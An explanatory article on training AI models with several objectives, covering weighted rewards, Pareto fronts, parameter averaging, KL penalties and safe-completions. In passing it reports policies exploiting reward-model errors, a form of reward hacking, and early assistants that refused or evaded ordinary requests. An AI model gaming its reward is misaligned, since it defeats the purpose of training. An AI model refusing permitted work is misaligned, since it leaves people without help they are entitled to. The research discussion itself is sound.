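# Blending Objectives in AI Training: When Mixed Rewards and Averaged Models Give Sound Intermediate Behaviour, and When They Fail

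## How a model is trained on more than one objective

Multi-objective training means training one AI model to meet several objectives at once, such as answering questions usefully and refusing dangerous requests. Objectives often conflict, so the developer has to decide how much each one should count. Most methods express that decision as an adjustable number. Developers hope that changing this number will move the model's behaviour smoothly from one objective towards the other.

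### Policies, rewards and reward models

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible response. It then answers by drawing one response according to those probabilities. A model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities is called a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes its policy to get higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The policy determines whether to turn the heater on at each temperature, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The setup for a language model is usually simpler, with the prompt as the situation, the whole response as one action, and a single reward at the end.

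Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer as one can for a room temperature. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by learning the reward from people's judgements. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and puts out one score. Its training ties the gap between two scores to the odds of a human choice:

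probability that a person prefers response 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by two points has about 88 per cent. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. In the last step, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

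A reward model only approximates human judgement, and it makes mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy that maximises only the learned score may exploit them. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that the first model's scores were higher than the second's, which suggests that the policy was by then learning the quirks of the reward model it was trained against. Lambert writes that in bad cases models repeat themselves, switch languages or fill their answers with special characters.

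The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. Developers usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They estimate it by sampling responses from the policy, subtracting the log probability that the reference model gives each response from the log probability that the policy gives it, and averaging the results. The divergence is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce. A multiplier, usually called β, sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move further away to increase the reward. Some developers use a very weak penalty. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 with divergences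 typically below 100, so the penalty seldom lowered the reward by more than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have left it out. When the penalty is strong, however, the trained model's behaviour reflects the reference model as well as the developer's chosen mixture of objectives.

### Why one reward is rarely enough

The best-studied conflict is between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for the two. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response; in the other, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful one. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, so the two objectives are partly opposed. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Of two responses, the fuller and better organised one ranks higher for helpfulness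 and lower for harmlessness. Annotators asked only which response was "better" would have to decide for themselves how to weigh the two, and the reward model would learn whatever they decided.

Early Anthropic models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues suggest that training went too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness, because a flat refusal is easy to learn and scores very well on harmlessness, while being helpful is hard. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

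Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness or on both. Of the judgements that at least one of the single-objective models got right, the mixed models also got right an average of 57 per cent on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on harmlessness tasks. Mixing did little harm to judgements about simple refusals but badly weakened resistance to answers that only look helpful. These networks came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are tiny by current standards, and size seems to matter a good deal. When Bai and colleagues made harmlessness count ten times as much in training a reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. So some of the interference is probably a limit of small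 networks, but a bigger network will not make the same response to the serial-killer question the best on both objectives.

Completeness and brevity conflict less sharply, because a medium-length answer is a sensible compromise, whereas half a set of instructions for murder is not. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, gives the case of a customer service chatbot, where the most helpful answer may need a long explanation but the customer has little time. Automatic measures of text quality can conflict in the same way. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that shorter, more precise descriptions can raise a text's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, but lower it on ROUGE, a related measure, because they leave more out. Without correction, RLHF tends to favour longer answers.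 Lambert describes this bias as so common that chat leaderboards such as AlpacaEval added a correction for it.

### Preference weights and the Pareto front

The simplest way to combine objectives is to give each one a preference weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. The developer multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their baseline settings included weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 respectively, a third for each, and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses a general form in which training maximises this weighted sum minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

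Most of the literature calls these shares "weights", the same word it uses for a network's parameters. Preference weights are a few numbers that a person picks to express how much each objective matters. Training sets the parameters, which number in the millions or billions and rarely have a meaning individually. When Rame and colleagues contrast a method that interpolates the rewards with one that "interpolates the weights", they mean the parameters.

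A few points on a chart show what a preference weight can and cannot select. Suppose a model can summarise a report in exactly five ways, and two rewards score each summary from 0 to 10, one for completeness and one for brevity. Completeness runs along the bottom of the chart and brevity up the side. The last three columns of the table give the weighted sum for three preference weights on completeness, with the remaining weight on brevity.

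| Summary | Completeness | Brevity | Sum at 0.2 | Sum at 0.5 | Sum at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a headline | 1 | 10 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| B, two sentences | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| C, a tight paragraph | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| D, a full page | 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| E, a rambling paragraph | 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

C is better than E on both objectives, which rules E out. The other four outcomes make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one objective means worsening another. On the chart, they run from A at the top left, through B and C, to D at the bottom right.

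A has the highest weighted sum when the preference weight on completeness is below one third, C when it is between one third and two thirds, and D when it is above two thirds. B never has the highest sum, because it beats A only when that weight is above 0.4 and beats C only when it is below 0.25. On the chart, B has a completeness of 4 and a brevity of 8, which puts it just below the straight line from A to C, where the brevity at that point is 8.5. A weighted sum picks the point furthest out in the direction set by the weights, and a point below the line between two others is never the furthest.

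B is an unsupported option, meaning that it lies on the Pareto front but no choice of preference weights makes it the best. A, C and D are supported. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) formally defines a solution as supported if some set of positive weights makes it an optimum of the weighted sum. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) separately classes borderline solutions as supported but not extreme. B would be one of these if its brevity were 8.5. It would then lie exactly on the line between A and C, tie with both at a preference weight of one third, and never be the only best option.

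B is still the best choice for somebody who needs a brevity of at least 8 and as much completeness as possible. In problems where the choices come in whole units, most efficient solutions may be unsupported, like B, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019).

Researchers disagree about whether language models have such dents in practice. Lu and colleagues argue that they do, and that fixed preference weights will miss parts of the front because the path from a network's parameters to its rewards is so far from linear. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, prove that under certain conditions each point on the front can be reached with some preference weight, and that training with a closeness penalty can meet those conditions. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the proof assumes the policy can take any probabilities, including a split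 between A and C, while a real network can reach only those its parameters and training allow. Even when every point can be reached, Jiang and colleagues find that a small change in the preference weight can move the outcome a long way along the front in one place and hardly at all in another.

### Three places to mix

A developer with several objectives can combine them at three points.

Reward mixing happens before or during training. The developer multiplies each reward by a chosen preference weight, adds the results, and trains one model on the total, so changing the balance normally requires another training run.

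Parameter averaging combines the objectives after training. The developer trains a separate model for each objective, all from the same starting point, then takes a weighted average of each parameter across the models. The best-known form is the "rewarded soup" of Rame and colleagues. The developer can change the balance between objectives by recalculating the average with a different weighting, without retraining the models.

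Prediction mixing runs several models together as they generate text. At each step, a program combines their probabilities for the next word. If one model gives "no" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, an equal average gives 0.5. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also applies preference weights during generation, but to a single model with several output heads.

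### From weighted sums to language models

The weighted sum is much older than language models. *ParetoChat* (2026) credits it to Zadeh's 1963 work on optimisation with several goals. A standard warning in that field is that the method can miss unsupported options. Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning extended both the method and the warning to systems that learn by trial and error. Lu and colleagues cite two publications from this research for the warning, by Roijers and colleagues (2013) and Hayes and colleagues (2022).

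RLHF developed separately, with a single reward. The main early reference in Lambert's history is a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of an agent playing Atari games. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The same year, Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together and measured the tension between them, which they believed nobody had done before. Methods designed for several rewards, including rewarded soups and *Safe RLHF*, followed in 2023. But in 2025 Shen and colleagues wrote that most training pipelines still collapse their various signals into one objective.

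Large developers have since moved towards training specialist models and combining them afterwards. Cohere made Command A by merging the parameters of specialised models. In a newer method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, one final model learns from all the specialists at once, on responses it writes itself. In September 2026, Lambert listed several large models made this way, with nine specialists used for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

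## What it can mean for behaviour to lie between two objectives

Developers who give two objectives equal preference weights usually want behaviour somewhere between the two. They check this by averaging each reward over many responses, but very different behaviours can have the same averages. A model that always writes medium-length summaries may get the same average scores for completeness and brevity as one that writes a headline half the time and a full page the other half. The difference may be only an annoyance in summaries, but it can matter a great deal when a model has duties towards particular people.

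### A driver with blackouts

Suppose a haulage company gives its staff an AI assistant. A driver tells the assistant in confidence that they have blackouts. Later the fleet manager asks it whether this driver is fit to drive. The assistant has a duty to keep the driver's confidence and a duty to disclose a danger to other people on the road. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 1, for how well some possible replies fulfil each duty.

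| Reply | What the assistant does | Confidentiality | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent | Talks about the driver's licence and record and leaves out the blackouts | 1 | 0 |
| Disclose | Tells the manager about the blackouts | 0 | 1 |
| Hint | Says it would think twice about giving this driver long routes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Refer (works well) | Declines openly to discuss health and refers the manager to the company doctor | 0.8 | 0.6 |
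| Refer (works badly) | Gives the same reply in a less favourable setting | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The hint serves both duties badly. It partly breaks the confidence by making the manager suspicious, but doesn't give the manager enough information to take the driver off the road.

How well the referral works depends on the company, and the last two rows are alternatives. If the assistant declines every question about health, the manager learns little from the refusal. If it usually answers such questions, declining this one reveals that the driver has a problem. A doctor who can see the driver the same day will probably find the problem, but if the doctor has a month's waiting list, the driver keeps driving in the meantime.

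### Five kinds of intermediate behaviour

A *graded response* contains an intermediate amount of something that varies by degree, such as length, detail or formality. The medium-length summary is an example. The hint is an attempt to reveal a secret by an intermediate amount, and it scores badly because keeping only part of the secret protects the driver very little.

In a *coin flip*, the model randomly gives one extreme reply in some cases and the opposite extreme in others. Nobody has to program this, because a policy that gives silence and disclosure a probability of 0.5 each already behaves this way.

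A *splice* puts both extremes into one response. The assistant might tell the manager that it cannot discuss the driver's health and then mention the blackouts. A more familiar splice is a stern warning followed by complete instructions for something dangerous.

A *case rule* chooses one extreme or the other depending on the facts of each case. The assistant might keep a driver's skin complaint confidential but disclose their blackouts. Professional codes often work this way, setting conditions under which a doctor or lawyer may break a confidence. The behaviour looks intermediate only when averaged over many cases, because each reply follows one extreme.

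A *third option* serves both objectives by doing something that neither extreme reply does, such as referring the manager to the doctor. When the referral works well, it scores 0.8 on one duty and 0.6 on the other, which is better on both than choosing between the extreme replies with a fair coin.

### The average outcome and the single outcome

An assistant that flips a fair coin to choose between silence and disclosure averages 0.5 on each duty. That is better on both duties than the hint, and better than the referral when the referral works badly. But in every case the assistant fails one duty completely, either exposing the driver or leaving the manager uninformed.

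Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning has names for the two ways of scoring this. *Scalarised expected returns* means averaging each objective over all the cases and then combining the averages into one number. *Expected scalarised returns* means combining the scores within each case and then averaging the results. ("Return" is the total reward from one run of a task, and "scalarised" means turned into a single number.) With f as the rule for combining two scores, the two quantities are:

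scalarised expected return = f(average confidentiality, average disclosure)

expected scalarised return = average of f(confidentiality, disclosure)

Suppose the company requires both duties to score at least 0.5. The coin's average scores meet this requirement, but it fails in every individual case.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which the ranking of two actions depends on whether rewards are averaged before or after they are combined into a score. The first action leads to rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the second always leads to (1, 1). The two rewards are multiplied to give the score. If they are averaged first, the first action gets (1.5, 1.5) and scores 2.25, which beats the second action's score of 1. If each outcome is scored first, the first action scores 0 either way, so the second action ranks higher.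 These figures leave out the discount on later rewards, which does not affect the ranking.

Multiplying the driver scores gives a similar result. The coin scores 0.25 when judged by its average outcome, above the hint at 0.09 and the poorly working referral at about 0.20, but it scores 0 when each outcome is judged separately, which puts it below both. The referral that works well scores 0.48 and ranks first under either method.

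Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that the distinction disappears with a weighted sum, because adding first and averaging first give the same result. At equal preference weights, silence, disclosure and any coin flip between them all score 0.5. Reward mixing trains on such a sum, so it does not favour a consistent policy over the coin flip.

The right criterion depends on who receives the outcomes. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed. A slow job matters little if the next one is fast. A patient, however, goes through a treatment once and doesn't benefit from other patients' better results. The survey recommends judging by the average outcome when the returns accumulate for the same user, and by single outcomes when each run is for a different person.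 The driver is in the patient's position, because keeping another driver's secret next week doesn't help the one whose secret is out.

Some organisations have reason to care about both the average outcome and single outcomes. Mertens and colleagues mention firms that want a low average waiting time but also want to avoid a few very long waits, which lead to bad reviews. They also simulated a month's work schedule for three people handling toxic substances, with a score that falls steeply as a worker's dose passes a threshold. Training on single outcomes produced a rotation that kept all three near the monthly threshold. Training on the average outcome protected the two more skilled workers and left the least experienced one with the heaviest exposure. This was a toy problem with three training runs per method, but it shows that averaging outcomes before scoring them, rather than after, can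 change which workers are put at risk.

The same issue affects proofs that every point on the Pareto front can be reached with some preference weight. These proofs rely on policies that can split their probability between options. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's value on each objective as an expected total, which is an average. On that definition, (0.5, 0.5) can count as reachable even when the only way to reach it is to flip a coin between silence and disclosure.

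### Telling the five apart

Average scores alone can sometimes rule out the possibility that a model is choosing at random between two behaviours. On a chart with confidentiality along the bottom and disclosure up the side, any random mix of silence and disclosure has an average on the straight line joining the two. The referral that works well lies above the line and the hint lies below it, so neither average could come from such a mix. Rame and colleagues made this comparison for rewarded soups. They trained one summarising model for completeness and another for factuality, and the averaged models scored above the line between them. The averaged models therefore did better than switching at random between the two specialists would, but their scores don't show what any single summary was like.

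A case rule can also score above the line. Suppose half of the drivers confide a skin complaint that doesn't affect their driving, and the other half confide blackouts. For the skin complaint, silence meets both duties and scores (1, 1), while disclosure scores (0, 1). For blackouts, the scores are those in the table. An assistant that keeps quiet about skin complaints and discloses blackouts averages 0.5 on confidentiality and 1 on disclosure. Deciding by coin flip reveals as many secrets on average, so it also averages 0.5 on confidentiality, but it averages only 0.75 on disclosure because it reveals half of the skin complaints and conceals half of the blackouts.

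To tell whether a model chooses between the two extremes at random or by a rule that depends on the case, one has to ask it exactly the same question many times and look at the individual responses. A model that chooses at random will give both extremes, while one that follows a rule will give the same one each time. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put each of 141 protein-design requests to 19 models five times. Recording only the most common kind of answer to each request would hide random choice, but they also calculated the share of the five attempts that ended in refusal, which would show it.

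A test for a case rule changes only the facts that ought to matter. The requests in *RefusalBench* come in sets of three that share a task but differ in how dangerous the target protein is. For each model, Weidener and colleagues subtracted the refusal rate on the harmless versions from the rate on the most dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses at random, however often it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals, so the overall rate was a poor guide to which models distinguished the cases.

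Changes that should not affect behaviour are just as informative. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. Across 20 models, 53 per cent of the sets of rewordings got only safe answers, 21 per cent got only unsafe ones, and 25 per cent got some of each. The mixed results could come from sensitivity to wording or from randomness, since many of the models were sampling their answers. Repeating the identical wording would distinguish between these explanations.

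Uppaal and colleagues also counted how often a model was safe on all three versions of a task, because average safety across requests doesn't show how unsafe answers are distributed among tasks. A model that gives one unsafe answer in every set of three is safe on two thirds of requests but never on a whole set. A model that is safe on every request in two thirds of the sets and unsafe on every request in the rest has the same average. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on more complete sets.

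Scoring the parts of a response separately reveals a splice, because each part does well on one objective and badly on the other. Recording only whether the model refused does not reveal it. Weidener and colleagues used five categories, from full compliance to no usable answer, and found that nine of 18 frontier models tended to hedge but still help with the most dangerous requests. Their partial compliance category covers answers that add caveats and leave out something substantial. Some of these answers may be sensible graded responses and others may be splices, and distinguishing them would require scoring the parts separately.

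To test whether a response is graded, we can ask for a little more or a little less. Adding a sentence to a medium-length summary should make it slightly more complete and slightly less brief. If a small change makes one score jump, as happens when a hint becomes specific enough for the manager to guess, the response was near a threshold and wasn't really graded.

A third option contains an element that neither extreme has, so we can test for one by removing that element and looking at what remains. Without the doctor, the referral is only a refusal and gives the manager nothing to act on. This test works even for the referral at (0.45, 0.45), which comparing averages would miss because it lies below the straight line.

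### Evasive answers

Early Anthropic assistants recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure, which looked like a blend of objectives but came from a crude rule. Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may have first classified requests as harmful or ordinary, then scored the answers accordingly. Flat refusals scored so well that training produced an assistant that was very hard to provoke into harmful answers but not very useful. The trained policies' harmlessness scores were at the top of the range found in the human comparison data, while their helpfulness scores stayed within the ordinary range.

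The researchers wanted a third option, a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". This was hard to learn from their data because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two responses, so the model learned what to avoid but little about what a really good reply would look like. Adding helpfulness prompts could not supply the missing examples, so the researchers planned to collect new comparisons in which people would pick the best response. Tanwar and Atanasova report that the original dataset was still being downloaded more than 28,000 times a month as of October 2026, and that over 500 public reward models had been trained on it.

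Later in 2022 Anthropic tried to train its assistant to be less evasive. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. In the new method, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to about ten written principles, then trained on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in the reward. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Their instructions were to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the test partly measured what the training was meant to improve, which seems fair because the aim was to change what counts as a good reply.

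### Safe-completions

OpenAI made a more explicit attempt at a third option in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the company's earlier safety training as a case rule in which the model either complied fully or refused, depending on what the user seemed to intend. They asked o3, a model trained this way, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance in two differently worded questions. It answered one in full and refused the other because it sounded more like a plan to cause harm.

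The replacement, used for GPT-5, teaches three kinds of response. The model can answer directly, give only general information that stays within the safety rules, or decline and suggest something useful instead. During reinforcement learning each response gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores within each response, so this is a case of scoring single outcomes. A complete answer to a dangerous question has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward. A flat refusal is safe but gets little reward, because it hardly helps. A refusal that offers good alternatives can get a high reward, because the helpfulness score also counts indirect help. A model that chose at random, with equal odds, between dangerous answers and useless refusals would get almost no reward,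 whereas an equally weighted sum of the scores would give it about half the maximum reward.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety rules, compared the two models' answers to 2,000 further prompts from the same pool, all about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85 per cent of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 per cent of comparisons and o3 in 32 per cent, and the rest were ties. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

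GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the training method. A controlled experiment with two otherwise matched models gives a better estimate. Human reviewers rated 90 per cent of answers safe with safe-completions and 87 per cent with refusal training, which the researchers treat as a match. The reviewers preferred the safe-completions model for helpfulness by 53 per cent to 30. Automatic grading showed better safety on ambiguous prompts and a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activities. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but some of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and higher marks for the safety advice or suitable alternatives that safe-completions trains models to add.

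A model can compromise by giving only general information, which is a graded response, or by turning the request into a safer task, which is a third option. Uppaal and colleagues compared the two on ambiguous requests. Of the answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to a high level, 58 per cent were unsafe, slightly more than the 52 per cent for direct answers. Of those that recast the request as a safer task and then helped with it concretely, 19 per cent were unsafe. This gap may overstate the benefit of recasting, because the models chose how to answer each request, and requests with an obvious safe alternative may have been easier to answer safely. Still, leaving out the steps did not guarantee safety, because a general account can reveal a weak point or explain how something works.

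A model can also recognise when it should hold back and still answer unsafely. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked that model what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4, which they describe as trained with safe-completions, often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

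## Adding rewards with preference weights

When the mixed reward includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, we can find the highest-scoring policy with a short calculation. We can use the resulting formula to see why changing the preference weights often makes a model switch between two extremes, and when it produces a compromise instead.

### The policy that training aims at

Consider one prompt and two objectives, with a preference weight of w on the first. Each response then has a mixed reward:

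mixed reward = w × reward 1 + (1 − w) × reward 2

Training tries to raise the average mixed reward while keeping down the penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the best policy. If a policy is the best possible, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve it. An extra sliver of probability must therefore be worth the same on every response. Its worth is the response's mixed reward, minus a penalty for how far the policy has already raised that response above its reference probability:

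mixed reward − β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) = constant

Solving for the policy probability gives

policy probability = reference probability × e^(mixed reward / β) ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same expression over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. When β is 1, the same leads multiply the odds by only 1.1 and 1.6. A response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

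Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, extend the formula to any number of objectives and to several kinds of penalty. The formula implies that if a developer trains one specialist model per objective, all with the same reference model and the same β, the specialists can be combined to give exactly the policy that reward mixing aims at. The probability of each response under that policy is the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of its objective's preference weight, rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Shi and colleagues use an approximate version of this rule to combine the models word by word as they generate text, which avoids training a new model for every balance of objectives.

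### Why the dial acts like a switch

Suppose the fleet manager asks about the driver with blackouts, and the reference model keeps silent with probability 0.4, discloses with probability 0.4 and hints with probability 0.2. Let w be the preference weight on confidentiality and let β be 0.1. At equal preference weights, silence and disclosure each have a mixed reward of 0.5, and the hint has 0.3. Their multipliers are about 148, 148 and 20. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 59.4, 59.4 and 4.0, and dividing by the total gives 48 per cent silence, 48 per cent disclosure and 3 per cent hints.

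| Preference weight on confidentiality | Silence | Disclosure | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 97.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 11.7% | 86.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 86.2% | 11.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 97.3% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Moving the preference weight from 0.5 to 0.6 looks like a slight change of emphasis, but it makes silence about seven times as likely as disclosure. The formula shows why. Silence has a mixed reward of w and disclosure has 1 − w, and their reference probabilities are equal and cancel out, so

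ln(probability of silence / probability of disclosure) = (2w − 1) / β

Leaving hints aside, silence goes from 10 to 90 per cent of replies within a band of preference weights about 2.2 times β wide, centred on 0.5. With β at 0.1 the band runs from 0.39 to 0.61. Outside it, turning the dial makes little difference. Bai and colleagues used a β of 0.001, and on the driver scores that would shrink the band to between 0.499 and 0.501. (Their reward models had a different scale, so this isn't an estimate for their assistant.)

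The switching point also depends on the reference model. If the reference model were nine times as likely to keep silent as to disclose, the trained model would be equally likely to do either at a preference weight of 0.39. With equal preference weights, it would still be nine times as likely to keep silent, because the two replies would earn equal rewards and training would leave the reference model's odds unchanged.

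With a larger β, the model's behaviour changes more gradually as the preference weights shift, but the weights also can't change it as much. With β at 1, equal preference weights give 41 per cent silence, 41 per cent disclosure and 17 per cent hints. Putting all the preference weight on confidentiality raises silence only to 62 per cent, and the model still reveals the blackouts 23 per cent of the time.

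Whatever the value of β, changing the preference weights changes how often the model gives each reply, but not the replies themselves. Intermediate weights therefore produce a random choice between replies. The hint's probability never exceeds the 20 per cent it had in the reference model. Although the hint is a compromise, each specialist gives it a probability of only 0.05 per cent when β is 0.1. Silence has a tiny probability under the disclosure specialist, but its probability of almost 1 under the confidentiality specialist more than makes up for this. At equal preference weights, silence is about 15 times as likely as the hint.

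Jiang and colleagues, who found that outcomes shift unevenly as the preference weight changes, derive a formula for how fast the outcome moves with the weight when a model makes a single choice. The speed is proportional to the product of 1/β, the variance of the difference between the two rewards under the current policy, and a factor that stays between 0.71 and 1. The variance is large when the model often gives replies that favour opposite objectives, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same reply. In the driver example, with β at 0.1, the outcome moves about 63 times as fast at a preference weight of 0.5 as at 0.8.

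They saw the same unevenness in training. In a toy game that trades the value of treasure against travel time, evenly spaced preference weights left the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes 17 times as wide as the smallest. Their method, SURF, estimates during training how fast outcomes change with the preference weight, and chooses weights that even out the gaps. This cut the ratio to 1.5. On a summarisation task with a small language model and a β of 0.05, the average ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9, though the second figure varied a lot between batches. SURF helps developers who want a range of summarisers to choose from. In the driver example, it would only produce coin flips with more evenly spaced odds.

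Real training may not even produce the coin flip that the formula describes. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the identity that a policy's score falls short of the ideal policy's by β times its KL divergence from the ideal policy. When β is small, a model can therefore behave very differently from the ideal and lose little. With equal preference weights and a β of 0.1, the ideal policy for the driver example scores 0.48 after the penalty, while a model that always keeps silent scores 0.41.

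So training gives the model only a weak reason to keep using both replies, and other forces may push it towards one of them. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average reward drives policies onto a few outcomes, even when others are about as good. The closeness penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) adds that even the ideal policy is often concentrated on a few outcomes, for instance when the penalty is weak. A developer who chooses a middle weight may therefore get a model that nearly always keeps silent or nearly always discloses.

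### When a third option wins

The result changes when the model can refer the manager to the company doctor. If the referral works well, it scores 0.8 on confidentiality and 0.6 on disclosure, so its mixed reward is 0.6 + 0.2w. Referral has the highest mixed reward when w is between one third and three quarters, so the developer doesn't need to set w precisely. Disclosure scores higher below that range, and silence scores higher above it.

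How often the model refers the manager depends on β and on the reference model. Suppose the reference model hints and refers with probability 0.1 each, and keeps silent and discloses with probability 0.4 each. At equal preference weights and a β of 0.1, the trained model refers the manager 48 per cent of the time and gives each extreme reply 26 per cent of the time. Lowering β to 0.05 raises referrals to 87 per cent. So although a weak penalty makes the switch between silence and disclosure sharper, it helps here because it also makes the model favour referral, which is a good reply. But if the reference model refers the manager only once in a thousand replies, the trained model at a β of 0.1 still does so less than 1 per cent of the time. The developer would first have to train the model to refer more often, for example by having it imitate sample referrals.

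If the referral works badly, it scores 0.45 on both duties, so its mixed reward is 0.45 at every preference weight. Silence has a mixed reward of w and disclosure has 1 − w. One of these is always at least 0.5, so no weight makes the referral the best reply. With the same reference model, equal preference weights and a β of 0.1, the referral's probability falls from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. With a β of 0.02, it falls to 1 per cent.

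### Why a weighted sum misses some options

The referral that works poorly is an unsupported option, like the two-sentence summary that no preference weight selected. The general argument about such options concerns the shape of the Pareto front and has five steps.

1. With fixed preference weights, the best option is the one with the highest weighted sum.
2. On a chart with one objective along the bottom and the other up the side, all points with the same weighted sum lie on one straight line. The preference weights determine its slope, and higher sums correspond to parallel lines further out.
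3. To find the best option, push the line outwards until it is about to lose contact with the last available option. Mathematicians call a line in this position a supporting line. Every available option lies on it or behind it.
4. Now take an option that lies below the straight line joining two others. Directly above it, on the joining line, is a point with a higher weighted sum. The sum at that point is an average of the sums at the two ends, so at least one end has a sum that is as high or higher. The supporting line therefore never touches the option in the dent.
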